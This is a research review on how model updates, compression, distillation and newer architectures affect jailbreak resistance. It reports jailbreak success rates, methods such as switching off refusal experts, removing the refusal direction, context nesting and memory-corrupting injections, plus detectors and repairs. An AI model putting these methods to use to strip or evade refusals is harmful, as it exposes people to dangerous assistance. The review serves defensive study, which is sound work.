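Comparing two versions of one company's model is a more direct test of erosion than comparing companies. Timm and colleagues used the same attacks on Grok 4.3 at the end of June and on its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

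The newer model was safer in biology but no safer, or less safe, in the other domains. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that greater capability simply makes a model easier or harder to break. The pattern would make sense if the company had worked on biology and largely left the other domains alone, but the test can't confirm that because the two versions may differ in many ways. The change in biology was also measured with only ten jailbreaks and an unreliable judge.

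The same test can't detect erosion at Anthropic or OpenAI. Their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either, and a test that both versions pass can't show which is stronger.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, upgraded its model without fixing an old vulnerability. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged. The risk grew even if the defences were no weaker, because the same jailbreak now unlocked a newer model.

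A company can also improve weak defences quickly. F5, which sells security products, ranks models with its own index. In F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom, while Fable 5 entered at the top for both security and capability. In a later ranking, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranked third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh, with the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 5 first. A vendor's index is weak evidence about any one model, and small differences near the top may mean little. But new defensive work explains Grok's move from last place to third within months much better than a change in general ability does.

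### The models of autumn 2026

Gray Swan, the company behind the 2025 contest, now publishes results for each new release. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

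All three rates are low for a single attempt, but the chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, 25 attempts would give about a 52% chance of at least one biological success against GPT-6.2 Astra and about an 80% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Biology defences were slightly easier to break than chemistry defences on all three models, whereas FAR.AI found the opposite. The two organisations use different requests and definitions of success, so comparing their results can't show that biology defences have weakened since July.

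Some companies' models are still easier to break than others'. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in the second half of November, attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of the 24 models to break, and on 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

Neither Gray Swan's summary of its newest releases nor FAR.AI's July tests cover Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Its safety against misuse depends heavily on the outer layers of defence. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and strong safeguards for hacking and biology make Fable fit for general release. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. This spares some researchers the safeguards' false alarms, but it requires Anthropic to judge correctly whom to trust.

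Relying on outer layers can also hide a decline in the model's own refusals. An example came to light before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. SecureBio had received access on 26 October to several variants of the model with different safeguards switched on. With OpenAI's biology classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under the same conditions. Every variant with the full production safeguards still refused, so testing only the finished service would not have revealed the problem.

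SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October and had the new configurations within a week, by 6 November. The early variant is the clearest example here of a newer model losing a protection that its predecessor had. The case also supports using layered defences, since the classifiers covered the gap until the repair. If the classifiers had failed on those requests, the early variant would have had very little other protection.

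## Do compression and distillation weaken a model's refusals?

Tests of a commercial service cover the version its developer runs, but many people use cheaper copies instead, especially of open-weight models. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies of the model that somebody evaluated, and a third party can often make one with a single command. People usually check that the copy is still capable but assume that its refusals are intact.

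### How a cheaper model could lose its refusals

Quantization stores each of a model's parameters, or weights, with fewer bits, typically 4 or 8 instead of 16. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If a group of weights ranges from −0.8 to 0.7, the allowed values are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.04 becomes 0. With 8 bits there are 256 allowed values, and the largest possible rounding error falls from 0.05 to about 0.003. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the original's size and nearly as capable.

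These errors are small, but a refusal can depend on very few words. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model with a copy of itself that had safety instructions. On harmful requests, the two differed most in the first 10 tokens of the reply and much less after about 30. A rounding error that changes one early token could therefore turn a refusal into an answer while barely affecting an exam score.

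Pruning deletes weights, often the ones closest to zero. The usual methods keep the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks, and may delete some that matter for refusing. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for signs of this in two Llama models. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal state largely controls refusal, so they measured how much compression changed that direction. On a scale where 1 means no change, copies with half their weights removed scored between 0.34 and 0.90, while quantized copies scored at least 0.99.

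Activation approximation simplifies activations, the numbers a model computes as it handles a request, without changing the model's weights. A developer can round them, set the smallest to zero so that the computer can skip them, or replace a compute-heavy function with a simpler one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* that harmful requests normally produce similar activations in a model's first layer. Approximation scattered these among the activations of harmless requests, which may make harmful requests harder for the model to recognise. Errors in the first few layers did the most damage.

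Distillation trains a small "student" model on a larger model's outputs. If those outputs are all solved maths problems, the student improves at maths but gets no examples of refusals, and the training may weaken any tendency to refuse that it already had.

### Studies that found harm

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested four quantization methods on two open models and found more harmful answers with all of them. A 4-bit method called AWQ raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered by about 17 percentage points, from 25.1% to 42.4%, with the same settings for how randomly the model chose its words. The paper's most striking comparison uses a baseline of 0.3%, but that was measured with different settings, so it overstates the effect of quantization.

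Activation approximation has larger effects. Zhang and colleagues sent 520 plain harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while setting a growing share of its activations to zero. They measured general ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

| Activations set to zero | Harmful requests answered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 8.05 |
| 10% | 5.00% | 8.05 |
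| 25% | 28.85% | 8.09 |
| 50% | 57.12% | 8.57 |
| 90% | almost none | 206.47 |

With a quarter of its activations removed, the model predicted text about as well as before but answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests. With 90% removed, it wrote gibberish. Rounding activations to 8 bits also raised the share of harmful requests it answered, to between 33% and 42%.

Quality checks can miss such failures. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 builds of six models, each build being one model in one number format. In ten builds, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the main quality score improved or fell by at most about two points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, a similar 4-bit method. But another popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points.

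Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, studied models meant for phones, vehicles and other devices with little computing power. They sent 100 plain harmful requests to six models before and after compression. Their headline measure counts refusals that disappeared, but they also report how many requests changed outcome in either direction. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of new refusals:

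| Model | 4-bit: refusals lost | 4-bit: refusals gained | 20% pruned: refusals lost | 20% pruned: refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Across the six models Li and colleagues tested, 4-bit quantization removed 34 refusals and added 46, and pruning removed 44 and added 40. These totals don't support their conclusion that compression systematically weakens safeguards. Pruning removed 14 of Llama-3.2-1B's refusals but only 2 of Gemma-2-2B's. Some of these changes may not be real, because the test counted any reply containing a word such as "sorry" or "dangerous" as a refusal.

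### The study that found the opposite

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 open models with up to 5 billion parameters against 12 attack methods, one of which was to make the harmful request directly. The average attack success rate was above 40% for 61% of the models, and 37% of the models answered more than half of the direct requests.

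Compression seemed to make models slightly harder to jailbreak. Quantizing the Qwen2.5 models lowered their average attack success rate, by 15.9% with AWQ. The average rate was 37.6% for a version of MiniCPM-1B that its developers had trained to leave many activations at zero, compared with 43.8% for the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues suggest that compression filters out noise that jailbreaks exploit.

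I think it is at least as likely that compression simply makes a model slightly worse at following a complicated jailbreak. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared different models. Among small models, those that scored higher on a general knowledge test were much better at refusing plain requests but more vulnerable to an attack spread over several turns. The weakest models often lost track of what the attacker wanted. MiniCPM fits this explanation. Its sparse version answered almost as many plain requests as the ordinary one (21.4% against 22.9%), and about 40% of the overall improvement came from a single elaborate attack.

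The results for distillation were worse. Wang and colleagues tested two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 27.1% of plain harmful requests, and the 7-billion-parameter one answered 51.4%. In nearly all their reasoning, the models began by working out how to answer and showed no sign of having noticed anything wrong. This is consistent with the steep fall in safety that Kini and colleagues found in distilled reasoning models.

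It is less clear whether distillation also makes jailbreaks easier. Averaged over all 12 methods, attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time against the smaller student and 38.4% against Qwen2-1.5B, an ordinary chat model of the same size. Yet Qwen2-1.5B answered only 10% of plain harmful requests. The two models differ in other ways, but the student's main weakness seems to be that it often fails to refuse direct requests.

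### Why do the studies disagree?

Bit width explains part of the disagreement. Kaya found no significant change in how often 8-bit copies of three models gave harmful answers. Refusals weaken quickly below 4 bits. With one method that Chen and colleagues tested, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 18.5% of harmful requests at 4 bits, 28.6% at 3 bits and 40.1% at 2 bits. But most of the conflicting results are for 4-bit copies, so bit width doesn't explain why they differ.

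The data used during compression also matters. Some quantization methods retrain the model on a small set of examples to make up for the rounding. After one such method, QLoRA, was applied with harmless examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 42.3% of harmful requests, compared with 85.3% when the method used just ten harmful examples. The results at 8 bits were almost the same, at 41.7% and 83.2%. Since 8-bit rounding alone does little to weaken refusals, the retraining probably caused most of the weakening.

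Pruning methods can also use example data to decide which weights to keep. When Chhabra and Khalili used general instructions to prune Llama 3, attacks that add adversarial text succeeded 13% of the time, up from 1%. When they used harmful requests paired with refusals, the rate rose only to 4%.

This result also casts doubt on their explanation for why pruning is more harmful than quantization, which is that pruning moves the refusal direction. The copy pruned with refusals was safer, yet its refusal direction had moved further from the original. Kadadekar's results cast doubt on the explanation too, because the direction stayed almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ build he examined, including those that lost most of their refusals.

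Quantization can also have opposite effects on how models handle plain requests and jailbreaks. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at full precision and 30.7% at 4 bits. Wang and colleagues found that smaller models from the same series resisted jailbreaks slightly better after quantization. Both results could be right, because a quantized model that refuses less often may also be worse at following a complicated attack.

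Broken answers can distort a safety score in either direction. In the activation study, the model looked safe at 90% because it produced gibberish. In *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B complied with 77.6% of unsafe requests, up from 56.7% before compression. But 42% of its replies were repetitive nonsense, up from 3%, and its score on a coding test fell from 41% to 9%. The AI judge may have counted some of the nonsense as compliance, which would make the compressed model look less safe than it was.

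Even after allowing for all this, two 4-bit copies can behave differently because their weights were rounded differently. Kaya tested this in November 2026. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. A different test supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. In that test, an AI judge found that Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations rose from 18.0% at full precision to 24.2% at 4 bits, and human labels suggested a larger increase. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

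Kaya then made copies with errors of the same size as the real rounding errors but in random patterns, and their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real errors appeared to reverse the change in behaviour, and doubling them made the change larger. With errors half the real size, Llama-3.2-3B predicted text almost as well as before but complied 5.8 points less often. The pattern of rounding therefore matters, and an ordinary quality check can miss its effect.

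This could explain why Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 23 points, while Kaya found almost no change with AWQ on the same model. They also tested different builds, and Kadadekar used plain requests while Kaya used jailbreaks. Counting individual lost refusals, as Li and colleagues did, can overstate the weakening, because in Kaya's tests even 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of requests, but the changes roughly cancelled out.

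### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to compress the model to 8 bits instead of 4, which takes about twice as much memory. Anyone without that much memory has to test their particular 4-bit build against the original. Kadadekar devised a first check that takes little compute and measures how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed. It flagged all ten dangerous builds and cleared about half of the 45 compressed ones, but he had tuned it on those same builds.

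Chen and colleagues' repair method, Q-resafe, has the original and quantized models answer the same prompts, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's answers. It changes only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. This cut the share of harmful requests that a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 42.2% to 1.8%, and took 1.2 hours of computing on a graphics processor. A faster version that changed fewer weights took half an hour and cut the share to 13.9%. At 2 bits, even the standard version left the share at 12.4%.

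To repair pruned models, Chhabra and Khalili strengthened the original refusal direction in one layer. The repair needs almost no computation and barely changed scores on five ordinary benchmarks. It reduced attack success by up to 41% in relative terms. In the worst case, a crudely pruned Llama 2 that answered 60% of plain harmful requests would still answer about 48% after the repair.

Zhang and colleagues designed a fix for the original developer to apply before anyone compresses the model. They added simulated approximation errors during safety training, which takes two or three extra lines of code. When they exposed ten models to the level of error that had done the most harm, the models answered at most about 1% of harmful requests, compared with 36% to 81% after the same training without simulated errors. The models trained with simulated errors also resisted three published jailbreak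 methods better. But the researchers measured usefulness by perplexity, which wouldn't show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

Including safety examples in distillation seems to remedy weakened refusals. Wang and colleagues tested two other student models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that had learned from examples of safety reasoning. Their average attack success rates were 6.7% and 1.6%, compared with 28.9% for the student without such examples.

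Safety training can make a model worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the "safety tax". Fu and colleagues attribute part of this effect to training the model to imitate finished answers. In their method, the model writes its own replies during training, and a copy of it with safety instructions corrects them token by token. The corrections are largest at the start of the reply, which determines whether the model refuses. On five reasoning models, this method gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than ThinkSafe, which relies on finished answers. The smallest models gained the most. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took four high-end graphics processors.

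### Do the results apply to frontier models?

Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Larger models may withstand compression better. In Li and colleagues' tests, 4-bit quantization removed 5 of Llama-3.2-1B's refusals and 2 of Llama-3.1-8B's. But Mistral-7B lost 9, more than the smaller Gemma-2-2B, so size doesn't reliably predict how many refusals a model will lose. Refusals also weakened in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the largest models in these studies. When Zhang and colleagues added simulated errors to its activations, it went from answering no harmful requests to answering 37% of them, with almost no change in perplexity.

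Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on closed models, because the companies don't let customers change how the model computes its answers. The companies can test the exact version they serve and repair it before release. Their outer filters should also catch some of the harmful answers a weakened model would give. But a filter that reads the main model's internal signals, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, could become less accurate if compression changes those signals, so the developer would need to check it again on the compressed model.

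Open-weight models are more exposed, but a determined attacker gains little from compression because anyone with the weights can remove the safety training directly. Those most at risk are people who build a product on a compressed copy and assume that the original's safety results still apply. A phone also has little capacity to run a strong filter. Wang and colleagues found that a small safety classifier roughly halved the success of most attacks on small models, but reduced the success of one of the more elaborate attacks by only 2%.

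## Do newer, more efficient architectures change jailbreak resistance?

Compression reduces the compute needed to run a finished model, but developers can also choose a more efficient design before training. The standard dense transformer uses all of its parameters on every token and compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Newer designs avoid some of this computation. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, state-space models keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, and diffusion language models generate many tokens at once.

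A new design might store refusals in a place that is easier to disable, or generate text in a way that old jailbreaks aren't suited to. To show that the design itself makes a difference, researchers would have to compare models with the same data and safety training. Very few published comparisons come close to that.

### Does refusal depend on a few experts?

In a dense transformer, each layer has one large block of parameters that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs:

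y = Σ pₑ × Eₑ(x),

where x is the model's internal representation of the token, Eₑ(x) is the output of expert e, and pₑ is the weight the router gives it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each of 48 layers, or 6,144 in total, and uses 8 per layer for each token. Only about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters work on any one token.

The experts develop their roles as they train with the router, and some become more active than others on harmful requests. *SAFEX* (2025) tested whether refusal depends on a few of these experts. In four open models, the researchers identified and switched off experts that seemed to control refusal. They also sent jailbroken versions of the same requests to the intact models.

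| Model | Experts switched off | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals when jailbroken instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

Twelve experts are only 0.2% of Qwen3's total, so a 22-percentage-point fall in the refusal rate is large. The choice of experts mattered, since switching off 15 picked by a cruder method lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points. But Qwen3 still refused most requests without the 12 experts, so other parts of the model must also contribute to refusal.

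Ordinary transformers can have the same weakness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that their safety can depend on a few attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens. A different training method spread safety across more heads and made the models more robust, without a general rise in false refusals. This suggests that safety is concentrated in a few heads at least partly because of how developers do safety training.

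Outsiders can switch off experts in a mixture-of-experts model only if its weights are open, in which case they could remove the safety training anyway. For a commercial service, the worry is that a prompt could change which experts the model uses. *SAFEX* found that jailbreaks activate different experts from plain harmful requests. Researchers have also built attacks specifically for mixture-of-experts, state-space and diffusion models.

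### The router or the experts?

Researchers disagree about which part of a mixture-of-experts model makes it refuse harmful requests. The router may send these requests to experts that produce refusals, in which case sending them to different experts should change the answer. Or refusal may depend on what the experts compute, whichever ones the router picks.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found more evidence that refusal depends on the models' expert subnetworks than on the routing between them. They note that earlier attempts to suppress refusal by changing the routing mostly worked only 20–40% of the time. When they instead removed the refusal direction, as earlier researchers had done in dense models, three open mixture-of-experts models answered 65–95% of harmful requests, so the design gave little protection against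 this known weakness.

Marbut and colleagues then repeated the test with a signal taken from a single expert. It had 78% of the full effect on average when they could choose where to intervene, but only 54% at the place that had worked best for the whole layer. How often the router selected an expert for harmful requests was a poor predictor of how useful that expert's signal was. They conclude that refusal is spread unevenly through the model.

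The router may still play a role, because the search that produced the 78% figure covered only experts that the router used at noticeably different rates for harmful and harmless requests. The chosen expert also may not produce the refusal itself, since each expert receives what earlier layers have computed about the request and may simply pass it on.

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what safety training changes. They trained OLMoE, a small open model, to refuse three types of jailbreak, which raised its resistance from 10–47%, depending on the type, to 99–100%. When they made the trained model process the prompt using its routing from before the safety training, resistance fell to 54–61%, erasing between half and three quarters of the improvement.

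Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the router, which had learned to send harmful requests away from the experts that complied. The training had only partly fixed those experts, so an attacker who finds a way back to them can get some of the old behaviour. Safety depends on both the router and the experts, at least in this model, and a good score after safety training doesn't show which of them has changed.

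### Repairing the experts

Liang and colleagues also propose a remedy. They look for experts that are more active when a jailbreak succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version of the same request. They freeze the router and retrain only those experts, which make up 10–15% of the total. They then freeze the experts and train the router to treat the jailbroken request like the plain one. They alternate the two stages, so the model can't meet its training goal by rerouting alone.

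With this method, restoring the original routing lowered OLMoE's resistance by only 4 to 6 points. Undoing the repairs to the chosen experts cut resistance from 100% to 31%, while resetting the same number of random experts left it at 92%. This is good evidence that the method found the right experts. The researchers also designed an attack to route around the repaired experts. It succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after the repair.

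The repair can also make a model refuse harmless questions. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on all three types of jailbreak, it resisted all of them in their test, but its false refusals on a set of harmless, sensitive-sounding questions rose from 5% to 24%. Ordinary safety training led to false refusal rates of 50–97%.

Routing-aware training fixes a fault that dense models can't have, but, as is usual with adversarial training, its protection also carried over poorly to unfamiliar attacks. After training on a single type of jailbreak, Qwen3 never resisted more than half the attacks of either other type, and usually less than a fifth. Against an attacker that adapted over several turns, a version of the method designed for conversations raised resistance from 20% to only 45–55%. The researchers haven't tested it on the largest models.

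### What can a compressed memory lose?

A transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes roughly four times as many comparisons. A state-space model such as Mamba reads the text in order and updates a memory of fixed size:

hₜ = Aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ × xₜ.

Here hₜ is the memory after t tokens and xₜ is the newest token. Aₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and Bₜ sets how much of the new token to add. Each token takes the same amount of computation, however long the text is. However, the research institute Ai2 explains that such models can struggle to recall precise details from earlier in the text.

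Suppose the memory keeps a fraction ρ of its contents at each token. After n tokens, the fraction left from the start is

ρⁿ.

If ρ is 0.98, about 13% remains after 100 tokens. If ρ falls to 0.3, less than 0.001% remains after 10 tokens. Real models have many memory channels that fade at different rates, and ρ describes the one that fades most slowly.

In Mamba, the input text affects how much the model forgets, so an attacker may be able to make it forget what it has read. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) reports an attack that lowered ρ from 0.98 to 0.32 and cut accuracy by 42 to 53 percentage points on tests of recall, long documents, maths and coding.

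That is a loss of ability, not yet a jailbreak. Developers often put safety rules at the start of a conversation, and a model with fading memory could lose them. But refusal training is stored in the model's parameters, which a prompt can't change. A model might forget a shop's refund policy and still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Memory loss could plausibly weaken jailbreak resistance, but this is unproven because Bonetto didn't measure whether models gave forbidden answers.

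Most large models of this kind are hybrids that keep some attention layers. IBM's 3-billion-parameter hybrid, for instance, has 4 attention layers and 36 Mamba-2 layers. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen, Kimi and Nemotron among the other families that use hybrid designs.

It isn't clear how much the remaining attention layers protect hybrid models. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) rates a memory attack alone as a high risk for pure state-space models and a negligible one for hybrids. It rates a memory attack combined with prompt injection as a high risk for hybrids and a medium one for transformers. These ratings are qualitative, and the negligible rating for hybrids seems at odds with the same researchers' earlier finding that memory attacks made Jamba, a hybrid, collapse on retrieval tasks.

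### Catching attacks on memory

Text that corrupts a model's memory leaves traces in the model's internal signals. Le Mercier and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect these traces. Their system runs each document through a Mamba model before passing it to the main model, so it can protect a model of any design. They tested it on 2,483 résumés into which they had inserted malicious phrases or harmless ones of similar form.

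The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The classifier scored 99.3% at picking out altered résumés when it had seen the same malicious phrases in training, and 91.6% when the phrases had an unfamiliar structure. Its score for marking the exact malicious tokens fell from 95.9% to 79.2%. All the attacks came from a list of 15 phrases, so the 91.6% is a better guide to real use than the 99.3%, and may still be too high.

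Bonetto's detector instead monitors ρ in every layer and raises an alarm if ρ falls too far. It scored 96.1% against ordinary attacks and 84.2% against the strongest attacker that adapted to it. He argues that a filter that checks only the model's output can miss these attacks, because the text may look normal while the model's memory is failing. The main tests used models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot has.

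Both detectors look for damage to memory, so they might miss a jailbreak that leaves memory intact. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) does test for jailbreaks, also by reading a small Mamba model's internal signals. But that model had no safety training, so the results can't show how well state-space chatbots refuse harmful requests.

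### Can a model take back a bad start?

An ordinary language model writes from left to right and never revises a token. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, called masks, and predicts all of them together. It keeps some predictions, leaves the other positions masked and predicts those again, now using words on both sides. If it writes 128 tokens in 32 steps, it settles an average of four tokens per step.

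The design could help with refusals, because a compliant opening doesn't have to commit the model to complying. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often produced compliant fragments early in the process, then replaced them with a refusal in later steps.

The researchers describe this as a stepwise reduction in risk. Let Dₜ be the chance that the reply is unsafe with t steps left. They assume that each step multiplies this chance by at most some number αₜ below 1:

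Dₜ₋₁ ≤ αₜ × Dₜ.

If every α were 0.9, for example, 32 steps would cut the risk to about 3% of its starting value. The measured risk fell during several attacks, although the researchers estimated it by looking for stock safety phrases. The formula is an assumption suggested by those measurements, and the design does not guarantee it.

It failed for one class of attack, which the researchers call context nesting because it depends on the context placed around a request. The risk then stayed high through all the steps. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, an AI judge found these success rates:

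| Diffusion model | Plain request | AI attacker that rewrites the request | Context nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 15% | 18% | 86% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 10% | 16% | 87% |
| Dream | 0% | 8% | 33% |

Context nesting also worked on 5 of 10 requests against Google's Gemini Diffusion, so the problem isn't limited to small open models. With only ten requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

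He and colleagues compared the diffusion models with GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, which had different data and safety training. The table shows how much such differences can matter, since context nesting succeeded more than twice as often against LLaDA as against Dream, even though both are diffusion models.

Some of the advantage may also be temporary, because a new design can look safe before attackers have adapted to it. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that attacks optimised for left-to-right models have to be reworked before they transfer to diffusion models.

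### An energy landscape for refusals

Bach and colleagues picture the writing process as a ball rolling through a landscape with two valleys, one for safe replies and one for harmful replies. Safety training raises a ridge between them and starts harmful requests on the safe side. In this account, a jailbreak either disguises the request at the start or interferes partway through to push the process over the ridge. The position in the landscape is

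ΔE = ln(chance of a safe reply / chance of a harmful reply),

which is positive in the safe valley and negative in the harmful one. Nobody can add up the chances of every possible reply, so the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to words typical of refusal and words typical of compliance.

The ratio of refusal words to compliance words can be measured before the model finalizes any token. It was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. When a harmful request was compared with a harmless one, the harmful request had the higher ratio 86–90% of the time. A developer could use this ratio as an early warning that takes little compute and no extra training.

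When an attack disguises the starting point, the warning ranked the attack above a harmless request only 15–49% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Bach and colleagues therefore add two signals that track how quickly the model's predictions change as it writes, since crossing the ridge takes movement. In their mathematical model, doubling the safety gap on both sides of the ridge quadruples the minimum effort needed to cross it. In their stress tests, every attack that evaded all three signals also failed to produce harmful content.

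The main experiments didn't include context nesting. If that method starts the process in the harmful valley, there may be no ridge to cross and so less movement to detect. The signals also have to come from inside the model, so the company running it can use them but an outside tester can't.

### How close are the comparisons to a fair test?

*SAFEX* compares two models from the Qwen3 family. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate by 48.4 percentage points for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and by 27.8 points for Qwen3-32B, a dense model. The paper attributes the gap to the mixture-of-experts design.

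The two models have similar total sizes, but the dense one uses about ten times as many parameters on each token. Size may not explain the gap, since *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026) cites HarmBench tests that found no link between size and robustness within model families. Those tests suggested that training data and procedure matter instead, and *SAFEX* didn't hold either constant. The gap is a reason to investigate mixture-of-experts models, but it can't show that the design caused the difference.

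IBM's Granite 4.0 family allows a closer comparison of transformers and hybrids. IBM's *granite-4.0-h-micro* and IBM's *granite-4.0-h-1b*, two pages of model documentation, give results on two fixed safety tests, where a higher score is better:

| Approximate size | SALAD-Bench, transformer | SALAD-Bench, hybrid | AttaQ, transformer | AttaQ, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 97.12 | 96.55 | 82.53 | 81.76 |
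| 1.5 billion | 93.44 | 96.40 | 85.26 | 82.85 |
| 3 billion | 97.06 | 96.28 | 86.05 | 84.44 |

The hybrids scored lower in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than 2.5 points. In the sixth, the hybrid scored higher, and the difference was the largest of the six. IBM's two mixture-of-experts hybrids scored slightly higher on both tests than either of the dense 3-billion-parameter models. If these designs weaken refusals, the effect on fixed questions is small.

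The 3-billion-parameter pair is the best matched. The Decoder article *IBM's Granite 4.0 family of hybrid models uses much less memory* reports that the models in that release were trained on the same dataset of 22 trillion tokens. But IBM describes their later training only in general terms, so the safety training may have differed. The two models also handle word order differently. Fixed questions can't test resistance to an adaptive attacker or in a long conversation, where a hybrid's compressed memory should matter most.

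Ai2's models would allow a better experiment. *Olmo Hybrid* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that is largely comparable to the transformer Olmo 3 7B but replaces some of the attention layers. Ai2 (2026) has released the hybrid's weights, intermediate checkpoints and training code. The hybrid learned from an improved mix of data, so the pair isn't perfectly matched, but a researcher could still give both models the same safety training and attack them in the same way. Nobody seems to have published that test as of early December 2026.

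## Does cheaper training spread capability beyond the reach of defences?

Cheaper training can weaken protection overall even if no single model becomes easier to jailbreak. Better chips and algorithms lower the cost of training, so more developers can afford to build a model of a given ability. Some of them won't spend much on safeguards, and even the leading companies differ widely in how much they spend. If a developer that spends little publishes its model's weights, an attacker can download a copy, remove its refusals and run it privately instead of jailbreaking a well-defended model.

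The danger depends on how quickly a capability spreads. Society could probably adapt over decades, but a few months may be too short.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on training computation:

p = f(i).

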